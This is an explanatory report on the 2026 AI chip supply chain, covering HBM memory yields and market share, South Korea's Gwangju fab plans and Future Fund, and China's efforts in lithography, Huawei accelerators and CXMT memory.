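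SK Hynix bonds the dies by melting the solder in the whole stack at once and then filling the gaps with a liquid compound. Samsung and Micron lay a film between the dies and press each one down with heat. The bonding method has a large effect on yield because dies this thin warp easily and a stack that traps heat will fail in use.

One bad layer usually ruins the stack. If each layer succeeds with probability y and failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability y^n. With twelve layers, 89% of stacks work if each layer succeeds 99% of the time, and 54% work if each succeeds 95% of the time. A maker needs about 13,500 dies for every thousand good stacks at the higher yield and about 22,200 at the lower. The gap widens in taller stacks. With sixteen layers, 85% of stacks work at the higher yield and 44% at the lower. In real production, fewer stacks fail than this formula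 predicts, because makers test dies before stacking them and build in spare connections.

### A lead that moved from one Korean company to another

Skill at stacking memory chips helped SK Hynix become Nvidia's main supplier. Its share of HBM revenue was 64% in the second quarter of 2025 but fell to 50% a year later. Most of Samsung's gain came in a single quarter, when its share rose from 21% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Jie's *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (2026).

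The move to HBM4 seems to have given Samsung a chance to catch up. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026. SK Hynix had trouble aligning the data signals in its version, which delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter, according to TrendForce. That is consistent with Bernstein's rough estimate, which put Samsung ahead in that quarter. The Swiss bank UBS expects the two companies to finish 2027 almost level, with Samsung shipping 41% of HBM measured by storage capacity and SK Hynix 39%.

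Samsung's gains cast doubt on SK Hynix's claim to investors in July that its advantages in yield, quality and customer trust "cannot be replicated in a short period of time". Samsung also has its own foundry, which makes the 4-nanometer base die for its HBM4, whereas SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC.

The two South Korean companies' combined share still rose from 79% to 83% over the year. Micron is their only large foreign rival for now, although Chinese companies are working on HBM too.

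### How HBM made other memory scarce

HBM uses far more silicon than ordinary memory of the same capacity. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits, and that the ratio would be higher for HBM4. The vias and the wide interface take up room on each die, and some working dies are lost during stacking.

Suppose a company processes 100 wafers a day and moves 20 of them from DDR5 to HBM. Those 20 wafers now yield only as many bits as 7 wafers of DDR5, so the company's total bit output falls by 13% and its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 20%. If the three large makers all do this while demand for ordinary memory is also rising, prices go up sharply.

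Demand rose as North American cloud companies signed supply contracts lasting several years and then ordered still more server memory, according to TrendForce figures in 박. DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.5% from the previous quarter. Older kinds of DRAM also became scarce because the three leaders had moved their lines to newer processes. This helped Nanya, a Taiwanese company that sells older types, raise its revenue by 60% in the same quarter. HBM contributed to the shortage by using up spare capacity that might have eased it, but it was not the only cause.

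SK Hynix's revenue passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) in the third quarter, more than four times the figure a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80%, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (2026). Surprisingly little of this came from HBM. Bernstein's estimates put the two Korean companies' HBM revenue at $16.3 billion, while TrendForce put their DRAM revenue at $128 billion. HBM was perhaps an eighth of the total, and a small share even if the HBM estimate is well off. Ordinary memory has become so profitable that it now competes with HBM for wafers. When SK Hynix's HBM4 ran late, the company moved some of that capacity to server and low-power DRAM.

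Price increases are limited because contracts cap the price of about half of the DRAM that customers buy, and makers of phones and personal computers can't absorb many more increases. TrendForce still expected average DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter.

### The Three Mega Projects

President Lee Jae Myung announced the Three Mega Projects on June 29, 2026, alongside the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix. The projects cover chips, AI data centers and physical AI, meaning robots and other machines that AI controls.

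Bae's *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (2026) sets out a plan for Samsung and SK Hynix to each build two memory fabs in the southwestern Honam region, for 800 trillion won in all. Companies would spend another 81 trillion won on HBM plants in central Chungcheong, which the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Seoul Bets Big* describes as a hub for advanced packaging. The government would put more than 30 trillion won over 15 years into next-generation memory and into chips that run AI inside devices.

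The government also promised to cut up to 12 years from the schedule for sites it had already approved, such as Yongin, south of Seoul. According to Foley & Lardner, that would move them from the 2040s to the mid-2030s. The state would lay power lines underground where overhead ones face opposition, and run approvals in parallel. This part of the plan may do more for Korea's lead than the southwestern fabs, because SK Hynix already has a building site at Yongin, within reach of its engineers and suppliers, and customers want the memory now.

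The announcement produced several totals, which count different things.

| Total, trillion won | What it counts | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | Southwestern fabs (800) and data centers to 2029 (550) | Almost all from companies |
| 1,461 | The same, plus Chungcheong (81) and next-generation chips (30) | Companies, except for the 30 |
| 1,558 | The three projects, in the president's office's count | No full breakdown |
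| About 2,500 | Chips (about 1,100), data centers (about 1,000) and other items | No full breakdown |
| 4,755 | Long-term plans of Samsung and SK within South Korea | Companies |

The first figure is from *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects* (Lee, 2026), and the second is the sum of the items in Bae's account. The official figure is from Theresia's *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power* (2026), which itemizes only the 800 trillion and 550 trillion won. Subtracting these and the smaller chip items leaves 97 trillion won, probably for the robot project, since the two lower totals leave that out. The 2,500 trillion won in 박's *AI·반도체에 2500조… ‘대한민국 대도약’ 시동* (2026) appears to include data center spending through 2035 instead of 2029. Bae puts the cost of the data center plan by 2035 at more than 1,000 trillion won.

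The largest figure, 4,755 trillion won, is the least useful for judging the new policy because more than half of it is for projects that were under way before June. It includes 2,030 trillion won for Samsung's sites at Pyeongtaek and Yongin and 600 trillion won for SK Hynix's at Yongin, according to Koo's newspaper column *To Keep Honam Semiconductors from Chasing a Mirage* (2026).

If investment is counted as 1,461 trillion won, the state's direct share is about 2%. Taxpayers may contribute more than that, because a 2025 law lets large South Korean chipmakers subtract 20% of their spending on facilities from their taxes. If that rate lasted and applied to the whole 800 trillion won, the tax credit would be worth 160 trillion won, over five times the new money for next-generation chips. The state also has to provide the dams and power lines.

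Dollar figures for the plan are unreliable because the won has strengthened. Yi's *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub* (2026) converted the plan's 800 trillion won at June's exchange rate. At the early December rate, the same amount is about $600 billion.

Whether the companies can afford the 800 trillion won depends on how long their high profits last. Based on the margin it reported, SK Hynix earned about 80 trillion won in the third quarter, so it would need five such quarters to pay half. No memory company has ever had many such quarters in a row, and the fabs will need money for years.

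### An "irreplaceable" Korea

On June 29, Lee described the aim as making South Korea a country "that no other country in the world can substitute for". In supply-chain terms, that means controlling a chokepoint, and HBM is already close to being one.

In a declaration at a summit in San Francisco on July 24, Lee promised that South Korea would be a trustworthy production base and supplier. He has not threatened to withhold memory. This strategy makes sense for a mid-sized ally of the United States. Customers that depend on South Korea and trust it have a reason to defend it and to sell it scarce goods in return. If South Korea refused to sell, or failed to make enough, they would have a reason to pay Micron or someone else to replace it. On this view, the shortage threatens South Korea's lead even while it makes Korean companies rich, and building fabs would protect that lead.

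At the summit, Korean and foreign companies announced chip partnerships worth $950 billion. A partnership between Samsung and the American chip designer Broadcom accounts for $200 billion of that and covers memory and foundry work from 2026 to 2030. The other $750 billion is for chips that SK would supply to Nvidia and other companies, according to the presidential official quoted in *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (The Korea Times, 2026).

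None of these deals was a firm order. Nam's *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (2026) describes the Broadcom deal as a memorandum of understanding and SK's deal with Nvidia, worth more than $500 billion, as a letter of intent. The sums also cover different things. The science ministry's list in 서's *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력* (2026) includes up to 2 gigawatts of data centers in the Nvidia deal and gives no sum for the memory that Microsoft agreed to buy. At its third-quarter rate of sales, SK Hynix would take in $750 billion in two and a half years, so the announcement may largely describe business the company already expected.

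Nvidia also agreed to give SK priority in the allocation of its newest accelerators, a small but concrete case of a country using its strength in one part of the supply chain to gain access to another. In October, SK Hynix said it had long-term agreements with 14 major customers, which is firmer evidence of demand.

### Saving the windfall

Memory profits have raised South Korea's tax revenue so much that the government has created a fund for the extra money. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said in July that the country should not "squander" it and that the fund would support the Three Mega Projects (Connor, *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom*, 2026).

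Jun's *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (2026) explains that the rules compare forecast revenue with a benchmark that grows at the average rate of the past ten years. If the state collected 400 trillion won last year and the average growth rate is 5%, the benchmark is 420 trillion. If the budget ministry then forecasts 500 trillion, 80 trillion goes into the fund. If a later forecast falls below the benchmark, the government can move money back into the ordinary budget. Tax revenue above the forecast can also go into the fund.

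The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on December 2 after a late deal between the parties. The Future Fund should start with 201.5 trillion won (about $151 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The government had proposed 162.3 trillion won in September, and unexpectedly high tax receipts account for the 39.2 trillion won increase.

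Chips will get only part of the fund, which has four purposes: help for young people with jobs and housing, new industries, regional development, and education. To pay for it, the government is also scrapping a 1972 rule that gives local schools 20.79% of domestic tax revenue. Regional education chiefs object, and the budget minister, Park Hong-geun, has promised that school spending will not fall.

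The fund's design has a weakness as industrial policy. It grows when memory prices are high and the chipmakers can pay for their own fabs. In a slump, when they might need help, the ordinary budget will be short of tax revenue and have a claim on the same money.

### Can the southwest run four fabs?

On July 6 the president's office chose the airport in Gwangju, the largest city in the southwest, as the site for the chip hub. The air force also uses the airport, and both civilian and military operations are to move to nearby Muan (*Gwangju Airport site chosen for southwestern chip hub* (Lee, 2026)).

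The schedule is tight. In August the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, set a 2029 target for finishing the first phase, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Jongkwan*. Lee told the defense ministry to move the air base's functions to a temporary site by the middle of 2028, which leaves at most 18 months between the aircraft leaving and the end of 2029.

Recent experience suggests this will not be enough. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Accelerate 'Honam Semiconductor Investment'* reports that Samsung took more than six years to get from its land agreement at Pyeongtaek in December 2010 to its first working line in 2017. SK Hynix chose Yongin in February 2019, broke ground six years later and expects to need about eight years in all. The ten-year figure that industry critics often cite for Pyeongtaek refers in that article to a single transmission tower.

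Most of the delay at Pyeongtaek came before construction. Samsung broke ground in May 2015 and was making chips about two years later. The state can speed up land purchases and permits, and it already owns the main site at Gwangju, but it can't do much to shorten the two years of construction. Even with perfect preparation, a fab begun in mid-2028 would open in 2030. It could open sooner only if builders can start on part of the base while aircraft are still using the rest.

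The four fabs need 6.3 gigawatts of electricity, more than the roughly 5 gigawatts the whole Honam region now uses. Honam has 23.3 gigawatts of generating capacity, but much of it is solar. Planners credit solar panels with only about 15% of their capacity, so by that measure the fabs would need 42 gigawatts of panels. Yoo Seung-hoon, an energy professor quoted in Bae and Yang's *Experts say Honam semiconductor cluster needs concrete plan* (2026), also warned that the rainy season can stop most solar generation for two or three days. Twelve of the region's thirteen main high-voltage lines will reach their limits by 2030. One of the six reactors at its only nuclear plant has already shut down, and a second was due to follow in September.

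Yoo asked for energy storage, gas plants and a line to the nuclear plants of the southeast. The government's August plan included the first two and promised to finish the first underground power line sooner. That month, both companies signed supply agreements with the state utility. They can probably get the power, but it will come partly from gas, which weakens one of the region's selling points, its renewable energy.

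**Water.** The climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised 650,000 tons of water a day, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects*. Yoo estimated that each fab would need 200,000 tons, or 800,000 for four, and said the ministry's own data showed shortages in the local river basins by 2030. Recycling could cover some of the difference.

In Bae's *Top ministers pledge full support for Honam semiconductor cluster* (2026), Kim replies that the region's seven dams hold about 1.5 billion tons of water and that it can find more than a million extra tons a day. He hints that much of this would come from unused water rights. Between 2015 and 2019, users in South Jeolla province drew only 29% of the river water their permits allowed. Reassigning the permits would not add water to the reservoirs in a dry year. The promised 650,000 tons a day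 would raise the province's use of river water by 28%.

The government is not considering desalination. Critics reject it because it takes about 3.6 kilowatt-hours per ton, but cost and building time are better arguments against it. Desalinating all 650,000 tons a day would take a steady 98 megawatts, about 1.5% of the power the fabs need.

**Staff.** Professors interviewed in *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects* thought that experienced engineers would have to move from the Seoul area because nobody else can start up a new fab to the required standard. Engineers already resist moving as far as Yongin or Pyeongtaek. Yoo Hoi-jun of KAIST, a leading technical university, recalled that Chinese companies once recruited Koreans by offering triple salaries, housing and international schools, and thought the chipmakers should prepare similar offers. Chonnam National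 University in Gwangju is training students for the industry, according to Park's *Chonnam National University positions itself as key partner in Korea's 2nd semiconductor* (2026), but graduates will not replace people who have run a fab for a decade.

Honam also has South Korea's weakest base of companies making chip materials, parts and equipment, according to government data in Wang's *South Korea's southwest chip hub plan faces supplier gap* (2026). Many suppliers are small firms that cannot easily open a second site.

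### Who chose Gwangju?

Opposition politicians say the government pushed the companies into the southwest, a stronghold of Lee's Democratic Party. Jang Dong-hyeok, leader of the conservative People Power Party, called it "arm-twisting". Critics can cite Lee's own description of the project as "a historic compensation" for a region that had suffered discrimination while defending democracy.

The government argues that the Seoul area is running out of land, power and water, so the next fabs had to be built elsewhere. Ministers said the decision belonged to the companies and they were backing it. Yoo Hoi-jun gave another reason to spread out the fabs, saying that in a power shortage near the capital, politicians would side with voters and might shut down the factories.

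The timing suggests that the companies did not choose alone. On June 24, industry reports put the investment planned for Honam and Chungcheong at 200 trillion won or more, and it was still unclear whether Honam would get full fabs. Lee was due to meet Samsung's chairman on June 25. By June 29, Honam's share alone was 800 trillion won. At the announcement, Samsung's chairman called Gwangju a candidate site. By November 29, Lee was saying that the country was "past the point of leaving things to companies alone".

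A politically chosen site can still be a good one, and established clusters elsewhere began with a government's decision about land. But if the state picked the site, the companies can reasonably ask it to pay when power or water arrives late. They have already said that infrastructure has to come before a timetable.

Samsung and SK Hynix were due to sign site agreements within weeks of November 30, according to Nam's *Chipmakers set to sign agreements for Gwangju facilities amid US tariff pressure* (2026), published that day. The agreements would divide the 8.26 million square meters between the two companies but would not be binding, and an industry official doubted that they would include construction dates or production capacity. Nam still thinks the companies would find it hard to withdraw after signing with the land ministry.

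The United States has become another obstacle. In late November the US Trade Representative cited the Gwangju project as an example of South Korea adding capacity "untethered to market conditions". The citation appeared in a report under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs against unfair trade practices, and Korean industry officials took it as preparation for tariffs or as pressure to build in America instead. The charge is odd during a shortage, when American cloud companies are asking for more memory, but it may be more convincing by the time the fabs open. Goldman Sachs and others have warned that the memory market could be oversupplied as early as 2027, two years before the first phase at Gwangju is due.

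## China's effort to build a complete chip industry

While South Korea is trying to stay indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, China wants to make every part itself so that no foreign government can cut its supply. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking machines and memory in stages since 2018. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that in August 2026 Li Chao, an official at China's state planning agency, said the country would step up efforts to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" across the semiconductor supply chain. The Communist Party had already used that phrase, and called for "extraordinary measures" to reach the goal, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026.

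Self-sufficiency is harder to achieve than a lead in one product, because the scarcest part limits the output of the whole supply chain. In 2026 that part was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If China could make logic chips for three million accelerators a year but HBM for only 300,000, it could build 300,000 accelerators with HBM.

### The Big Fund, local money and pressure on buyers

The central government's main tool is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It buys shares in chip companies, much as the US government did with Intel, and can later sell them and reinvest the proceeds. It has had three phases, with capital of 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Most of the first phase went to fabs, and a larger share later went to equipment and materials. Shareholders have pledged about 687 billion yuan in total ($103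 billion at the exchange rate of late 2026), but the fund has spent less than that. Six state banks pledged 114 billion yuan of the third phase and said they might take ten years to pay it in. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against several of the fund's managers, including its president.

Cities invest as well. Hefei, an inland provincial capital, raised most of the money for the first fab of CXMT and kept supporting the company through years of losses. CXMT is now China's largest DRAM maker. Local officials in Wuhan backed a foundry called HSMC, which announced a 128-billion-yuan plan but collapsed by 2021 without making any chips.

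CXMT also raised money by listing in 2026 on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Hsiao (2026), in *CXMT listing signals acceleration of China's memory self-sufficiency strategy*, argues that the listing helps China pay for more DRAM capacity with less foreign capital. High memory prices have probably helped more than the listing. CXMT sought to raise 29.5 billion yuan in the listing, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was four times that amount.

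Chinese fabs need customers as well as money, but Chinese cloud companies that could choose have preferred Nvidia, whose chips are faster and run software that their engineers already know. Late in 2025, according to press reports, the government told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips and told chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. It published neither instruction. Such orders give domestic makers the sales volume they need to learn to produce more efficiently, but their customers get slower chips and have to do extra engineering work.

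Chinese buyers have shifted away from Nvidia. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, for a 34% market share. Huawei shipped 572,000, for a 28% share. American restrictions and Chinese pressure both contributed to the shift, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

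### Advanced logic chips without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its most advanced chips with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) kind. A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one pass:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. k describes how well the fab runs the process, and about 0.28 is close to the practical limit. At that value, the best DUV machines, which use 193-nanometer light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, reach a half-pitch of 40 nanometers. Standard EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometer light and have a numerical aperture of 0.33, reach about 11 nanometers.

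SMIC gets below 40 nanometers by splitting a dense pattern into several sparse ones and printing them one after another, placing the lines of each pass between those of the last. Two passes halve the spacing and four quarter it, so four DUV passes can in principle match one EUV pass.

Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of error. If a chip has 20 fine layers and each pass spoils 0.5% of the dies, 90% of the dies survive with one pass per layer. With four passes per layer, 67% survive, and the lithography machines make 80 exposures per wafer instead of 20. Real fabs replace some exposures with steps that deposit and etch material, which frees the lithography machines but lengthens other stages of production.

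According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin accelerators fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit about 20% more, but TSMC is also improving, and Epoch AI expects it to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

SMIC does not publish yields for these processes. In early 2025, press reports put the yield of the logic dies it made for Huawei at about 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. Those dies came from an older process, so the figure is only a rough guide to 2026 yields. Huawei's designs suggest that yield is still a problem. Its main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, and the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because the 950 depends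 much more on SMIC than the 910C, which relied heavily on dies from TSMC.

Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−A×D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26% of the large dies would work, compared with 45% of the small ones. A wafer of small dies would therefore provide 70% more usable silicon.

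Poor yield does not seem to be what limits Huawei's AI chip production in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.07 million accelerators of the 950 family this year, which require 2.14 million logic dies. About 143 dies of 400 square millimeters fit on a wafer. At a 40% yield, Huawei would need some 37,000 good-quality wafers in the year, or 3,100 a month, and at 20% it would need twice as many. Outside estimates put SMIC's advanced capacity in the tens of thousands of wafers a month. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips use some of that capacity, but these figures are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that memory is the tighter constraint.

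### The missing lithography machines

SMIC's DUV machines come mostly from ASML, so the most advanced part of China's chip production still depends on foreign equipment, spare parts and service. Chinese lithography is well behind. In 2024 the industry ministry listed a domestic DUV machine that could align one layer with another to within 8 nanometers, while ASML's comparable machines are accurate to about 2 nanometers or better. The gap matters more in repeated patterning, where an error of 8 nanometers could push a line halfway into its neighbor.

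SMIC began testing a better domestic DUV machine in 2025, according to press reports. Other reports that year described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which former ASML engineers had helped build. The prototype generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect domestic advanced lithography until after 2030. Even with a working prototype, China would still be far from having a machine that can print thousands of wafers a day without stopping.

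China has done better in other chipmaking equipment than in lithography, and repeated patterning helps those suppliers because it shifts work from lithography to etching. Ma reports that the equipment maker Naura has developed an etching process for a future type of DRAM that stacks memory cells vertically. Stacking could add capacity without printing finer lines, which would suit a country short of lithography machines.

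### Huawei's Ascend accelerators

Huawei designs most of China's accelerators. On September 17, 2026, David Wang, one of its rotating chairmen, said the Ascend 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of its original schedule, and the company plans a new generation each year through 2029. Huawei also admitted that its supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), so the earlier launch date is a poor guide to how many chips customers will get.

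Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT share a logic die, but the PR's memory moves 1.6 trillion bytes a second and the DT's moves 4 trillion. The PR is for "prefill", the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. The DT is for training and for writing the answer, which need much more memory traffic. Epoch AI infers that the PR uses something close to the cheap memory in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity, so that Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the DT. This is a sensible way to work around a shortage, although a data center then needs both chips to serve users well.

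The 950 can do about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI compares the value for money of the 950DT and Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar. A customer who mainly needs bandwidth could reasonably buy the 950DT even without government pressure.

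The 960 should roughly match the H100 in computing speed. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* lists the planned Atlas 960 system at 15,488 chips and 30 exaflops (30 billion billion operations a second). That is about 1,940 trillion operations a second per chip, against nearly 2,000 trillion for the H100. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 trillion bytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Each chip will therefore need twice as much memory as a 950DT, and memory is the part that Huawei lacks.

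### Linking many weaker chips

Large AI models run on many chips at once, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them with very fast links, so that they behave almost like one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, connects 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei plans to release the Atlas 950 at the end of 2026, with more than 8,000 chips in 128 racks covering 1,000 square meters.

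Huawei claimed in 2025 that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of the 72-accelerator system that Nvidia planned for 2026. It would use more than 110 times as many accelerators, so each Nvidia accelerator would have about 17 times the computing power of each Huawei one. Epoch AI puts the gap on paper in 2027 at 17.5 times.

The method uses a lot of power. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 drew about 560 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's system. The Huawei system did 1.7 times as much arithmetic with 3.9 times the power, so each operation took 2.3 times as much energy. Older logic chips use more energy per operation, and the optical links between racks also use power. Many Chinese data centers can get electricity more easily than advanced chips, so the tradeoff may suit them.

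Linking chips makes a given stock of them more useful for one large job, but it does not add to the country's total compute. The 320,000 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would be enough to fill about 40 Atlas 950 systems. The approach has spread beyond Huawei. Zhang reports that the computer maker Sugon opened a cluster in July that can hold more than 100,000 domestic accelerators. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's, so buyers have to adapt their programs, and the chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed in use.

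For the longer term, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its technique for stacking layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack logic, on a TSMC process several generations ahead of SMIC's.

### CXMT's record quarter

China has come much closer to the leaders in ordinary memory. CXMT's revenue reached 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 613% from a year earlier and 19% from the previous quarter, according to Zhang. Its chief executive credited more capacity, faster ramp-up at its fabs and higher prices.

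Higher prices probably account for most of CXMT's sevenfold rise in revenue. The investment bank Nomura estimates that the company's capacity will grow from 280,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 350,000 at the end of 2026, an increase of 25%. Denser chips and better yields also add to output, but not nearly enough to explain the rise. CXMT also grew more slowly in the quarter than the world DRAM market, which TrendForce found had expanded by 24.5%. Its revenue of $17.8 billion was about 9% of TrendForce's total.

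CXMT has made technical progress without EUV, though. In September it announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM, which it makes by splitting a layer into four DUV exposures. 虎嗅's *长鑫存储宣布第五代DRAM技术平台G5量产，工艺达1c节点级别* (2026) places it near SK Hynix's most advanced generation, which uses five or six EUV layers. The new process puts at least 50% more dies on a wafer than the previous one, but that counts dies before testing, and CXMT has not published its yield. Industry estimates still put its cost per bit above that of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, a disadvantage that will matter more when the shortage ends and prices fall.

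### How far Chinese HBM has come

Reports about Chinese HBM seemed to contradict each other in the second half of 2026. In September, 虎嗅 described CXMT's HBM3E as in trial production, which the company had not confirmed. By late October, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported on October 28, citing two people familiar with the plans, that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concluded on November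 25 that no Chinese maker was making HBM in volume.

On December 5, Chinese sites reported that CXMT had begun mass production of HBM3E, though the company had not announced it. *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (快科技, 2026) and *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) both rely on a single research note by the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The bank wrote that its own checks showed CXMT starting HBM3E production in November with a yield of about 40%, and that the company aimed for 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027.

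The reports are consistent if "mass production" means that CXMT has started making HBM3E for customers in small amounts. Reuters had predicted a start between late October and late December, and a November start would have left little time to reach high volume before Downing wrote. The yield is less certain. Two days before Morgan Stanley's report, Nomura put it at about 25% after final testing, and the banks may have measured at different stages. If every loss came from stacking twelve layers, 25% would mean that each layer succeeds 89% of the time, 40% would mean 93%, and SK Hynix's 70% would mean about 97%. SK Hynix and Samsung also had low yields, perhaps 10 to 20% according to 快科技, when they began making HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT's start is respectable.

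Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to supply about 800,000 accelerators in 2027, leaving more than 80% of China's AI chips without it. CXMT's 17.1-billion-yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year, according to 林.

Huawei also ships accelerators with its own brand of HBM and has not said who makes it. 快科技 thinks it is a custom design separate from CXMT's standard product. Any outside estimate of Chinese HBM is therefore incomplete, and the unidentified supply could include domestic production as well as foreign dies.

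### Chinese output measured in compute

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in total computing power is larger, because the average Nvidia accelerator is several times as powerful.

Total processing power, the measure used in American export rules, corrects for this. It is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 15,800. The Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion, for a score of 8,000, or 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations, for a score of 12,500, or 0.79 of an H100. The 910C scores higher than the 950 because its logic dies are much larger.

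| Accelerator | Units, 2026 | H100-equivalents per unit | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

The unit numbers and the two company totals come from Epoch AI. Huawei's output is 3.8% of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range goes no higher than 6%. The 950DT estimate includes 240,000 units with Chinese HBM, which looks optimistic if CXMT started production only in November. Without those units, Huawei's output would be about 3.3% of Nvidia's.

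Four other Chinese designers, Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon, together had 19% of the Chinese market in the first half of the year, against Huawei's 28%, according to IDC. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, and the proportions held all year, the five companies would make about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is rough because IDC counts shipments and the smaller companies' chips vary widely in power. China's share of the world total is lower than 6%, since the comparison leaves out the accelerators that Google and Amazon design.

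Much of Huawei's 2026 output also depends on foreign memory that it could not easily buy again. The 910Cs use a stockpile of Samsung HBM and smuggled stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. The 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs that use smuggled memory account for about 380,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM to supply 800,000 accelerators in 2027, which would equal about 400,000 H100s if they were all 950DTs. The total would be the same for 960DTs, because the same memory would supply half as many chips, each twice as powerful. Next year's domestic HBM would thus do little more than replace the foreign memory that is running out.

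### Did the restrictions help China?

Many Chinese analysts, and some foreign ones, think that American restrictions sped up the industry they were meant to hold back. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Eric Xu, another Huawei chairman, said export controls were forcing the company to build its own supply chain or risk obsolescence. Market figures partly support this view. Nvidia has lost ground, and companies that once struggled for customers are growing fast. In May the accelerator designer MetaX began mass-producing a chip made entirely with a domestic process, according to Ma, and its third-quarter revenue rose 367% to 1.5 billion yuan.

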